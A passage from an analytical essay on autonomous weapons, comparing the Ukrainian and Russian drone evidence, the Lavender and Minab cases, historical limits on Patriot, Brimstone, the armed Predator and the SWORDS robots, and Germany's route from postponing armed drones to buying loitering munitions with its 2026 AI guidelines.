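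Investigators examined the wreckage of that drone and of other Molniyas that had come down in the city. The drones had video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They also carried Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small robotics computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the Russians had not encrypted the module in the drone that struck the city, so specialists could read its contents. The specialists found images of the terrain, which the drone could match against its camera view to stay on course, and code that showed which kinds of object the software had been trained to recognise and attack.

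Reporters photographed the modules in two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed what the photographs showed. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article. For that drone, readers depend on Ukrainian officials, who speak for one side in the war. Their account is probably right, since it fits the radio silence and the evidence from the similar drones. If the Russians had encrypted the module, investigators would have had only the missing antenna and a common computer as evidence.

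Experts also differ on how autonomous the drone was. Amy McAuliffe, a specialist in weapons technology, calls its autonomy partial, because people picked the general area and the software only the final point of impact. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. (The CSIS study mentions civilian casualties from the V2U, but "casualties" also covers the wounded.) Bondar's description fits the ICRC's definition better, because no person chose which object to hit after launch.

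The strike provides little evidence about recognition errors. If the investigators are right, the software may have identified the propane tanks correctly, and the drone then hit a building it could not avoid. People had already decided to send explosives to a petrol station in an inhabited city, and better software would have made the drone more likely to reach the tanks there.

Ukraine has run similar trials. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told The Times that a fully autonomous system had attacked fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea over several months, and that no civilian had died, according to Censor.NET's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*. Ukraine doesn't control Crimea, so its officials could hardly have checked every impact. A Ukrainian manufacturer has also confirmed a one-off test near Bakhmut, apparently the same event as the reported "Terminator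 mode" attack of 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they met, and that two Russian soldiers died. Drones with those instructions don't need to distinguish military targets from anything else, so the test is no evidence that software can.

### Lavender and the ten percent figure

The best-known error figure for telling fighters from civilians comes from Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system that a halt on autonomous targeting would not stop. Responsible Statecraft, an American online magazine, writes that Lavender reportedly gives every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that they are a Hamas militant. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine first reported on the system in April 2024, relying on anonymous intelligence officers. It reported that staff had checked several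 hundred randomly chosen names by hand, found the system right about 90 percent of the time, and then received approval to use its lists widely. It also reported that the system had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. If the 10 percent error rate held for all of them, about 3,700 were marked wrongly.

The Israeli army told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It has also said that +972 exaggerated the role of these tools.

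If the check happened as reported, the sample was a reasonable size, and thirty errors in 300 would put the true error rate between roughly 7 and 14 percent. But the staff compared the software's answers with their own judgement of who belonged to Hamas, which may share the software's errors, and no outsider has seen the sample. Belonging to Hamas also does not by itself make someone a lawful target, since the organisation ran a civil administration. The figure covers only the people marked, not their relatives and neighbours who died in the same strikes. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, cites reports that such systems contributed to greater civilian harm in Gaza, partly because of limits in their accuracy.

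### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They were Tomahawks, cruise missiles that fly to targets people have given them. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites UN and Iranian officials who said at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three missiles hitting in quick succession and puts the toll at 165 or more.

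Satellite images show that the school lay inside a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* found that guided weapons directly hit the school and 12 structures in the compound. It raised the possibility that American planners had relied on outdated intelligence, and concluded that the United States broke the law of war by failing to take all feasible precautions.

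US officials confirmed that AI processed intelligence and helped analysts identify potential targets in the wider campaign, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Democracy Now!'s *Speeding Up the "Kill Chain"* identifies the system as Project Maven, which relies on Palantir's technology and incorporates Anthropic's model Claude. Democracy Now! reported in March that the Pentagon was investigating whether the system had played a part in the school strike.

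It is not publicly known whether any software proposed the school as a target, whether an analyst relied on such a proposal, or whether the error came from an old target list that no AI had touched. The Pentagon had still issued no official statement in July, according to *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026). The essay argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, and puts more emphasis on the risk that such systems amplify existing failures.

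In November, the law professors Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) assessed on the available evidence whether the strike had violated the law of war, in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*. A day later, they addressed American accountability in *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*. Neither legal question depends on whether software was involved, because an attacker has to verify the target however it got on the target list.

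A suspension of autonomous targeting would not have stopped the Minab attack, since people approved it and carried it out with a conventional missile. Supporters of autonomous weapons say that machines could make fewer mistakes than people, and the attack shows how bad human-approved targeting can be. But armed forces seldom publish an error rate for their target selection, so there is no reliable figure for either people or machines.

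### Which benefits are confirmed

Resistance to jamming is the best-confirmed benefit, partly because the evidence comes from the people under attack. A drone with no radio link has no control signal to jam and doesn't reveal its operator's position. Ukrainian crews in Zaporizhzhia found the autonomous Molniyas hard to detect and had to bring them down with interceptor drones, which they first managed in late June.

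Terminal guidance very probably improves the chance of a hit, but how much is uncertain. McAuliffe reports that in November 2025 a Ukrainian drone lost its link after its operator had chosen a Russian tank, and the guidance software completed the attack. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law says its module, which starts at $150, raises hit rates two to five times, but the company has a commercial interest in that figure.

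A government can have this second benefit without autonomous targeting. Ukraine's defence ministry guidelines, as McAuliffe describes them, require a person to verify the target before the final phase, although it's unclear how the Crimean trials fit that rule. Russia counts it as human control if someone can set the drone's parameters or deactivate it. Software that selects targets also makes it possible to attack where no link survives long enough for a person to choose, which matters most for long-range strikes. Beskrestnov expects Russia's long-range Shahed drones to start identifying targets with AI because jamming will make satellite navigation unusable.

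Autonomous drones would plausibly also need fewer operators, since each aircraft would no longer need its own pilot, but the Ukrainian and Swedish trials did not measure this.

The public evidence does not confirm that autonomous targeting reduces civilian deaths. A trial could test part of the claim by showing trained operators and the software the same scenes with civilians in them and counting the wrong choices each makes. If the operators erred 2 percent of the time and the software 1 percent, the trial would need about 2,300 scenes for each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

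## How have armed forces held back automatic functions before?

When armed forces have held back automatic functions before, they have usually done so without trial data of this kind. Four cases, mostly from 2000 to 2008, show how such limits begin and end: a British anti-tank missile, the American Patriot air-defence system, the first armed Predator drone and a small armed robot that the US Army sent to Iraq. Only the missile and Patriot could select targets by themselves. People controlled the Predator and the robot remotely, so those two cases are useful mainly for showing how officials stopped them. Popular accounts get some of these cases wrong, especially the robot's.

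### Britain's Brimstone missile

British jets carry the anti-tank missile Brimstone. In what the RAF calls indirect mode, a crew can launch it at vehicles they cannot see, according to an RAF description on the website Think Defence. The missile's radar then searches the ground and steers it to a vehicle. No person chooses that vehicle, so in this mode Brimstone is an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition.

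The RAF expected the Brimstone missile in 2001, but upgrades to its software and to the Tornado jets that would carry it took until March 2005, according to CSIS. By then Britain was fighting insurgents, and its rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may fire, now required a person to watch an attack until impact. Defense Media Network explains that a school bus full of children looks much like a pickup truck full of insurgents to Brimstone's radar. The rule seems to have covered attacks in general, and a missile that chose its own target vehicle out of the crew's sight could not meet it.

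The RAF responded by changing the missile. It issued an urgent operational requirement, a British procedure for buying equipment quickly in wartime. CSIS dates this to 2007 and Army Technology to May 2008. Engineers added a small laser seeker to the nose and left the radar in place. With the new version, someone marks the target with a laser beam and the missile homes in on the reflection, so a person chooses the vehicle and keeps watching it. According to FlightGlobal, Sir Glenn Torpy, then head of the RAF, presented the change as a gain rather than a restriction, saying it would "provide more capability against the targets we're up against at the moment". In 2011 FlightGlobal reported that the RAF had ordered more of the new missiles to replace those used over Afghanistan and Libya.

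Brimstone kept its autonomous mode. MBDA's *Brimstone datasheet* (2023) lists three modes: laser guidance for static targets, laser and radar together for fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings, and "fire-and-forget" attacks on several targets at once. On 19 October 2026 the Ministry of Defence said that clearances were in place for using the latest Brimstone on its Protector drone, though it is unclear which modes they cover. In a war against armoured columns, under different rules of engagement, forces could use the third mode without any new decision about the technology. The limit on its use applied to a particular war, and complying with it did not require anyone to establish how often the radar picked the wrong vehicle.

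### Patriot's automatic mode before 2003

Patriot defends troops and bases against missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever it has classified as a threat unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the contractor took the automatic mode from Safeguard, a short-lived system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A mistaken launch would have been a minor concern in a nuclear war, but Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft.

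Before Patriot entered service in January 1984, Hawley and his colleagues found the automatic mode too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning the software could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. On that evidence, the Army's first guidance restricted the mode itself, ruling out its use against aircraft.

The restriction lasted until the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles that arrived too fast for operators to work through each engagement by hand. Crews switched to automatic mode, even though the fault that had led to the restriction remained. The Army was proud of the results, although analysts later disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped. After the war, it kept relying on automatic mode and gave crews less training. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 about the dangers and argued for caution, without success.

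### The Tornado and the F/A-18

For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders assigned Patriot batteries to stop ballistic missiles and gave them no general role against aircraft. Batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. These limits gave friendly pilots little protection, because the software classified each target as a missile or not.

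Late on 22 March 2003, an RAF Tornado began its descent towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer matched the descent to the flight profile of an anti-radiation missile and showed its crew a missile coming straight at them. The crew sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

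The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the RAF's inquiry. The criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, most likely a power failure, that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler identification check, and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. If the battery's crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The Army had trained the crew to fire early and trust the system, and they followed their rules of engagement. They made the decision to fire with little information beyond what the software had shown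 them.

Patriot units then put their launchers on standby. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any launch. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, by his account, radar interference made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on the screens. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only for them to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor hit it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

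US Central Command gave a different explanation, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said operators at two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile, and the centre ordered the launch. Central Command's summary did not explain how so many people could mistake a plane for something much faster. Hawley's version does, and *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, also describes Patriot radars creating false tracks when they worked close together. If Hawley is right, the precaution taken after the first shootdown helped cause the second, because commanders had left the automatic function running and relied on a different switch to hold it back, and under pressure an officer forgot, or did not know, what the switch would do.

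The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, then barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive before approval can be given, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Hawley calls it lucky that no more missiles came. The Air Force still held the authority to approve firing when he wrote in 2017.

### What the Patriot inquiries found

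The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. But over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. The identification system performed very poorly, batteries had little information about the airspace beyond what their own radar showed, and the operating method was "largely automatic". The board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

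It also estimated that Patriot radars might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they did so two million times, and the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once per million observations, there would have been two wrongful engagements on average, about as many as occurred. Testers would have needed about three million encounters without a mistake to show beforehand, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate was no higher than one in a million.

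No peacetime trial could have managed that with real aircraft, but exercises had already shown the Army that the identification system was weak, and the board remained "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. *Machine Failing* blames the way the Army bought software. The contractor worked through a fixed sequence of stages, and operators tried the result only near the end, when changing the design cost too much. In the invented example of the defence ministry, waiting and testing had a high value only because the ministry acted on what it learned.

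Hawley is more worried about the human check. American missile defences had operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control". Nobody had clearly defined the term, and in his experience it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the console. People are bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in correctly within a minute. Hawley argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew becomes "a de facto fully automated system". After 2003 the Army taught crews to question the computer's classifications and added oversight of launch decisions. But it did not lengthen training much, and Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests.

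### A legal hold on the armed Predator

The Predator was a slow surveillance drone flown by a crew in a ground station. In June 2000 the American general John Jumper ordered an Air Force office called Big Safari to arm it with Hellfire, an Army anti-tank missile. This raised a legal problem because the United States and the Soviet Union had given up ground-launched cruise missiles of intermediate range in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. According to Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator*, the treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that flies by aerodynamic lift and delivers a weapon. Read literally, this definition covered an armed Predator.

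The hold that followed was partial, and engineers kept doing the work it allowed. *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011) reports that the Air Force at first allowed analysis but no changes to any aircraft. Congressional leaders approved the project in September, which let mechanics install some hardware, but they still could not attach a missile to a complete aircraft until the treaty question was settled. They took a Predator's wings off, propped them on sawhorses and ran wires from a missile on one wing to the computer in the fuselage. By 17 October they could do nothing more without a ruling. Major General Michael Kostelnik told the journalist Ramon Lopez that the demonstration was "on hold".

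In December 2000, the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense's *Compliance Certification of Predator Tests and the DARPA/USAF X-45A* recorded that review groups for three arms-control treaties had found the planned tests lawful. The approval covered only those plans. Any change that might raise treaty concerns, such as basing armed drones in Europe, the example in the covering memo, had to go back to the reviewers. Flight tests due to start on 17 November 2000 began on 16 February 2001.

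The legal hold probably delayed the armed Predator by weeks, or three months at most. In September 2000, unarmed Predators over Afghanistan twice filmed a man whom analysts took to be Osama bin Laden, but the armed version was far from ready then. Its new targeting sensor was not due until mid-December, and engineers had never fired a missile from the aircraft.

A second question, who would fire, was harder to settle. In 2001 the White House wanted armed Predators ready for use against bin Laden by 1 September. George Tenet, the CIA's director, asked what the chain of command would be and who would take the shot. Whittle writes that on 4 September officials were still divided over whether the CIA could legally use such a weapon, and that the Air Force had not quite finished it. A week later al-Qaeda attacked the United States. Three days after that, armed Predators were in Uzbekistan, and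 one fired its first missile in combat on 7 October, with its crew in a ground station in the CIA's car park. The attacks seem to have settled the question within days, after months of discussion had failed to. Germany's later argument over armed drones, which also began with remotely piloted aircraft, lasted far longer.

### The SWORDS robots in Iraq

SWORDS, a small tracked vehicle with a light machine gun, had no automatic targeting to suspend. A soldier drove it and fired the gun from a terminal. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) gives an almost entirely false account of the robots rebelling against their own side and the Army then retiring them from combat.

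The US Army had planned to send 18 armed robots to Iraq in the spring of 2005, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*. Only three had arrived by August 2007, and *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007) reports that a shortage of money was holding up 80 more that the Army had approved. Soldiers in Iraq immediately put the three behind sandbags, under orders to keep them in fixed positions. One reason was "involuntary movements", according to *Gun-toting robots*.

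Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems, told a conference in 2008 that the turret had moved without a command. He said the gun had never fired by itself, but "everybody lost confidence in it", National Defense magazine reported. The manufacturer, Foster-Miller, counted three uncommanded movements, all before the robot passed its safety certification. A loose wire caused one, a broken solder joint caused another, and the third happened when a motor burned out and the robot slid backwards down a hill. Gizmodo printed the company's account, which might be suspect because Foster-Miller was defending its product. But Fahey also wrote in an email that the robots were still deployed.

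The loose wire and the solder joint were easy to repair, but the order to stay put did not produce any rules for armed robots. National Defense called this a "chicken or the egg" problem, because the Army had not worked out tactics for such robots and could not do so until it had enough of them to train with. Nobody could learn how to manoeuvre a robot in a fight from three that stayed behind sandbags. The order was therefore close to the option that the defence ministry's calculation rated worst, which was to wait without learning.

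### Who set the limits, and what ended them

Patriot and the Predator each went through more than one limit, so the four cases yield seven.

| Limit | Who imposed it | Written rule | What ended it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brimstone's autonomous mode | Commanders, through rules of engagement | Existed already | An engineering change got round it |
| Patriot's automatic mode, 1984 | The Army | Issued with the limit | Wartime need in 1991 |
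| Patriot launchers on standby, 2003 | Commanders in the war | Unclear | The second shootdown |
| Patriot's authority to fire, 2003 | The Air Force | New rules of engagement | Still in force in 2017 |
| Predator weapons tests | Air Force and Pentagon officials | A certificate with conditions | A legal ruling |
| Use of the armed Predator | Officials who could not agree | Apparently none beforehand | The attacks of 11 September |
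| SWORDS movement | Commanders in Iraq | An order to stay put, but no tactics | Apparently nothing |

The Predator tests are the closest precedent for pausing an activity until its rules are settled. Officials halted one activity, reviewers answered a specific question in writing, and the activity resumed under a condition. The narrow question helped, because lawyers could answer it by comparing a test plan with a treaty. Nobody had a similar document for deciding whether an intelligence agency should kill people with a drone.

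War both loosened and tightened restrictions. It removed the 1984 restriction on Patriot and ended the argument over the Predator, but the loss of two friendly aircraft led to the strictest limit in the table. The Air Force could keep that limit partly because no more ballistic missiles came. A commander under missile attack would have found it much harder to leave Patriot switched off, and in 1991 crews facing Scuds kept it on. A restriction with no exception for such an emergency is likely to fail in one, so its drafters would do better to write the exception themselves, for example by allowing automatic fire against ballistic missiles in airspace closed to friendly aircraft.

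All of these limits predate the AI recognition software on today's drones. It is unclear whether any armed force has since switched off a fielded AI targeting function while officials wrote rules for it. A defence ministry could do this through a software update without telling anyone, so the lack of an announcement would be weak evidence that it has never happened.

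## How did Germany go from postponing armed drones to buying loitering munitions?

Germany took more than eight years to decide whether to buy armed drones, while the legal hold on the armed Predator lasted a few months. Its governing parties had agreed not to buy them until the legal and ethical questions had been examined. This was a delayed purchase by the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, rather than a suspension, but it is still the clearest national case of a government withholding a weapon while the country debated whether to have it.

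The drones in that argument had crews who would choose every target by remote control. In 2026 Germany bought loitering munitions, some of which can attack after losing contact with their operators. It signed the first contracts before its guidelines on AI in weapons took effect.

### A condition without a deadline

In the 2013 coalition agreement that set out their programme for governing together, the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats (SPD) agreed to examine the legal, constitutional and ethical questions before buying new kinds of weapon, with combat drones as the main example. They also rejected extrajudicial killings, which the SPD (2021) later said individual states were carrying out with armed drones.

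The same parties renewed the condition in 2018. They decided to lease the Heron TP, an Israeli drone that can carry guided missiles, but to leave it unarmed for the time being. A separate decision on arming it would follow a broad public debate and a detailed assessment under international law, constitutional law and ethics, according to SWP (2020), a Berlin research institute that advises the government and parliament.

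The agreements listed the questions but set no deadline and did not define what would count as an answer. SWP writes that the debate had been dormant for years when the defence ministry revived it in 2020. For much of that time, Germany waited without learning anything. In 2020, members of the Left Party asked the federal government when it would regard the required assessment as finished. The government replied by pointing to a report that the ministry had sent to parliament on 3 July.

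### The 2020 debate

That report, the defence ministry's *Bericht des Bundesministeriums der Verteidigung an den Deutschen Bundestag zur Debatte* (2020), followed a series of public events between 11 May and 3 June. The ministry also answered written questions, including one asking why the Royal Air Force, bound by the same law as Germany, had killed so many bystanders in Afghanistan. The ministry replied that British and American weapons there had often been more powerful than necessary, and that it had chosen the Heron TP partly because it could carry much smaller charges.

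Lawyers at the Max-Planck-Institut told the Bundestag, the German parliament, that neither international nor constitutional law specifically forbids buying armed drones or generally forbids using them. Their statement covered only drones that people steer. It left out automatic weapons because, they wrote, these were not part of the discussion.

The ministry strongly recommended arming the Heron TP and published principles for its use that took up demands from the SPD. After a Bundestag hearing on 5 October, the SPD's defence specialists signalled that they would agree to arming the drone. The party's regional associations in Berlin and Baden-Württemberg opposed it, as did its organisation for older members and the left-wing group Forum DL21, according to that group's *Anschaffung bewaffneter Kampfdrohnen* (2020).

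In December 2020 the SPD refused its consent, saying there had not been enough debate. This stopped the purchase because the SPD was part of the governing coalition. In a motion of 15 December, the Greens, then in opposition, asked the government to give up armed drones altogether. *Keine Bewaffnung von Drohnen* (Göring-Eckardt and Hofreiter, 2020) argued that none of the Bundeswehr's eleven armed missions at the time offered a realistic scenario for using them.

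Opponents also objected to people killing from a safe distance, like players of a computer game. The defence analyst Ulrike Franke (2021) called that unfair to the operators, writing that a crew of several people flies each drone, analyses its data and controls its weapons.

### The approval and its rules

An SPD project group studied armed drones for six months and reported in October 2021. It warned that hackers might misdirect the drones and said they must not become a lasting threat to civilians. In April 2022 the Bundestag allowed the Bundeswehr to arm the Heron TP. The decision also covered missiles, training, maintenance and simulation, according to the parliamentary question printed in the Bundesregierung's *Bewaffnete unbemannte Luftfahrzeuge für die Bundeswehr*.

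The principles of use that came with the approval largely followed those the ministry had published in 2020:

- A pilot in the area of operations controls the drone. A German crew in Mali could not fly from another continent, as the first American Predator crews did from the CIA's car park.
- The Bundeswehr may use the drone only on missions that the Bundestag has approved. Parliament sets the framework in the mandate for each mission.
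- Extrajudicial killings are ruled out.
- Humanitarian law and the rules of engagement apply as they do to any other weapon.

The SPD, the Greens and the Free Democrats promised to make armed drones possible, subject to binding conditions, in the coalition agreement they signed in late 2021. The Greens had accepted armed drones within a year of their motion asking the government to give them up. The agreement came before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, less than two months before the vote, so the war cannot be the only reason the delay ended.

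The war probably made the vote easier and faster. *#DrohnenDebatte2022*, a poster from the German Aerospace Center, compares the public debate before and after February 2022 and finds that the debate shifted and the perception of threat changed. Because the agreement and the invasion came only a few months apart, nobody can say how long the three parties would have taken in peacetime.

### What the delay cost

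Metis' *Unbemannte Systeme* (2022), a study from the Bundeswehr University in Munich, counts eight years of discussion before the decision. The SPD's refusal accounts for only about sixteen months of that.

Those sixteen months of delay probably did little military harm. The Bundeswehr had planned to station the Heron TP in Afghanistan from 2021 and in Mali from 2024, according to the question the Bundesregierung answered in *Kosten und Nutzen der „Drohnendebatte“*. German troops left Afghanistan in June 2021 and Mali in December 2023, so armed German drones would hardly have flown over either country even if the SPD had agreed in December 2020.

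The harm from the whole eight-year delay is harder to estimate. German soldiers were on patrol in both countries, and armed drones might have protected some of them. The Greens' claim that no mission needed the drones and the ministry's urgent recommendation to arm them cannot both be right, and neither side had figures on attacks that a drone would have stopped. Franke points out that many states, including European partners, bought drones while Germany was still debating. She saw little sign that Germany's choice would affect how far the weapons spread, so the delay had little value as an example. The Bundeswehr may also have missed out on experience it could have used after 2022.

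### The 2026 contracts

The Bundeswehr signed contracts for loitering munitions with the German companies Helsing and Stark in February 2026 and with Rheinmetall in April. It is buying thousands of them to help deter Russia, Berliner Zeitung reports, and a tank brigade stationed in Lithuania is to receive them first, from 2027. The army first tried such munitions in a tactical exercise in November, also in Lithuania. Presse Augsburg reports that the orders are worth several billion euros and that some of the munitions are meant to attack at high speed without a data link.

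Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, named Helsing's HX-2 and Stark's Virtus in Industriemagazin's *Politologe Sauer* as examples of one-way drones that can select and engage targets themselves. The ministry says that the Bundeswehr uses no fully autonomous systems and that people keep full control of its AI-supported systems, according to e15's *Německá armáda testuje zbraně řízené umělou inteligencí*, a Czech account of a Bavarian broadcaster's report. Sauer and the ministry can both be right, because the ministry defines a fully autonomous weapon much more narrowly than the usual literature on the subject, such as the ICRC's.

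The ministry published its principles for armed drones almost two years before parliament let it buy the missiles. With loitering munitions, the purchase came first. The journalist Wilhelmine Stenglin reported that the Bundeswehr had approved it while it still had no strategy for using AI, and that the ministry had promised one for the autumn. The strategy took effect on 9 April 2026, about two months after the first contracts. Humanitarian law and the weapons review applied to the munitions throughout, but parliament could not check the first contracts against specific rules on how much a person must do before a munition attacks.

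Members of the Bundestag asked the government that spring what it had learned from the years of argument over armed drones. The Bundesregierung's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026) answers that the armed forces need AI-supported weapons to defend the country, and adds only that the Bundeswehr always follows the law when it uses AI. Asked who would be responsible if a software error led a weapon to attack civilians, the government said it could assess this only case by case.

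### What the guidelines require

The BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) covers all uses of AI in the ministry and the armed forces, from office work to weapons. Its tone is very different from that of the 2013 coalition agreement. The ministry wants officials applying it to make responsible use of AI possible without substantially restricting or delaying it, and to take into account that moral preferences change in times of crisis and conflict.

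The passage that drew the most attention distinguishes human control from human interaction. The ministry writes that a person takes part in selecting and engaging targets "whenever possible", but that not every use of a weapon requires this. How much a person must do depends on the circumstances, and may be less in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city.

Control, in this sense, consists mainly of what people do before the launch. The ministry lists conditions that it shares with France, and several of them can be applied to a munition hunting tanks:

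- The people who use it have suitable training and understand how it works and how its surroundings affect it.
- They can evaluate and monitor its reliability.
- They set and validate its rules of use, and fix the goal, the types of target, the duration and the area of each mission.
- Testing and certification have shown that it is reliable and predictable, and lawyers have carried out the weapons review.
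- People within a responsible chain of command decide to use it and answer for any violation of the law.

These limits are close to what the ICRC's reading of the law would require, but none of them obliges anyone to look at the tank before the munition hits it.

The testing rules are stricter than the testing described in published accounts of the Ukrainian and Swedish trials. A high-risk system must pass every case in a test set, and people who did not develop the system must validate it. How much a pass proves depends on the number of cases in the set.

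The ministry defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one meant primarily to use lethal force against people alone, which perceives, assesses, decides, acts, evaluates and learns without any human influence or control. This excludes munitions built to destroy tanks and any munition whose software does not learn. Germany can therefore call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in the Geneva talks and buy these munitions without contradicting its own definition.

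### Praise and criticism

Sauer called the document "practically textbook" because it does justice to the complexity of the problem, according to Presse Augsburg, citing the Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung. His earlier remarks to Industriemagazin explain why. He thinks the demand for a "human in the loop" at every attack is too crude, and gives the example of a frigate facing nine fast incoming missiles, where nobody could or should authorise each shot by hand. He wants the user to understand the situation, predict what the weapon will do and be able to influence it where necessary, so that responsibility for the result is clear.

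The frigate example is a good argument against requiring a person at every attack, but a weak one in the case of the munitions in Lithuania, which will search land where civilians live and may be out of contact. Sauer himself mentions loitering munitions as a case where the aims conflict in practice.

Jutta Weber, who studies technology at the University of Paderborn, objects that the document leaves completely open where a human must decide in the kill chain, the sequence of finding, selecting and attacking a target. Ralf Stegner, an SPD politician who chairs the Bundestag's subcommittee on arms control, saw "an effort" but "not yet the gold standard".

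Weber's objection looks right, because people have understood the policy so differently. Security.Table's *Edition 477*, a defence briefing that saw the guidelines early, in May, presented them as a move away from the human in the loop. Deutschlandfunk (2026) stressed that people must set and validate the rules of use. Sonnewald wrote in *KI und Krieg*, a report for the broadcaster ZDF, that the Bundeswehr still held to the principle that a person must release every weapon.

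In November a ministry spokesman told the Berliner Zeitung, for its article *„Atomkrieg aus Versehen“*, that the decision to use military force must remain with humans without any gap. He did not say whether a human must approve each attack or only give permission once before launch, and he did not name the systems concerned. Sauer and Weber are partly addressing different questions, since he is judging whether the ministry has understood the problem and she is asking whether a soldier could tell from the text what it forbids.

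### When the data link fails

The Bundestag's research service, which advises members of parliament but cannot bind the government, examined this gap in November. Ismar's Süddeutsche Zeitung article, *Bundestagsgutachten sieht Bedenken bei „Kamikazedrohnen“*, reported on the service's unpublished opinion. The researchers see a "special challenge" for human control when autonomous weapons work without a continuous data link or lose it for technical reasons.

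According to Presse Augsburg and Berliner Zeitung, the researchers argue that a soldier who defines the target and triggers the launch has not yet exercised enough control. It also matters whether someone can still step in during the flight, for example because civilians enter the danger area or it becomes clear that the attack would cause many casualties. If nobody can call the munition off, the researchers consider its use compatible with humanitarian law only in very limited circumstances, such as in remote deserts or on the high seas.

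Nobody can call back an artillery shell either, and armies fire shells lawfully every day. The difference is mostly flight time. Suppose civilians come near a target in a town at random, on average once every half hour. The chance that someone arrives during a shell's one-minute flight is about 3 percent. If a munition flies for 20 minutes without a link, the chance is 49 percent. On open water, where a civilian boat might pass the target once a month, the chance over the same 20 minutes is about one in 2,000. The figures are invented, but they show why the researchers would make exceptions for the desert and the sea.

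The same arithmetic suggests that the opinion may be too strict about terminal guidance. If an operator has chosen the tank and the link fails only for the last ten seconds, the chance of someone arriving in that time is about half a percent, lower than with the shell. The legal doubt is greatest for a munition that searches for its target alone, and the German public does not know how long the munitions on order can search this way.

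Natali Gbele, who works on international law at the University of Munich, made the same distinction to the Bavarian broadcaster. She said a person can determine the target with many partly autonomous weapons, but a loitering munition can look for targets itself, so that only the AI controls the final situation.

In a statement that the Bundestag published on 16 November, the government confirmed that soldiers must break off an attack immediately if an enemy surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. It said that the same law applies to drones as to other weapons, and that officials thoroughly review every new weapon. But a soldier who has lost the link to a munition cannot see an enemy surrender or stop the munition. Even if the law demands only what is feasible, as the government might argue, the soldier could have foreseen losing the link, especially against an army that jams as much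 as Russia's, and could have chosen a smaller area or another weapon.

Nicole Gohlke, a Left Party member of parliament, accused the government of knowingly accepting violations of international law and asked the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, to explain how people could keep effective control until impact. Four days before the government's statement appeared, the Bundestag had rejected a Left Party motion whose demands included a binding ban on weapons that independently select and attack people.

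### Whether the debate changed the rules

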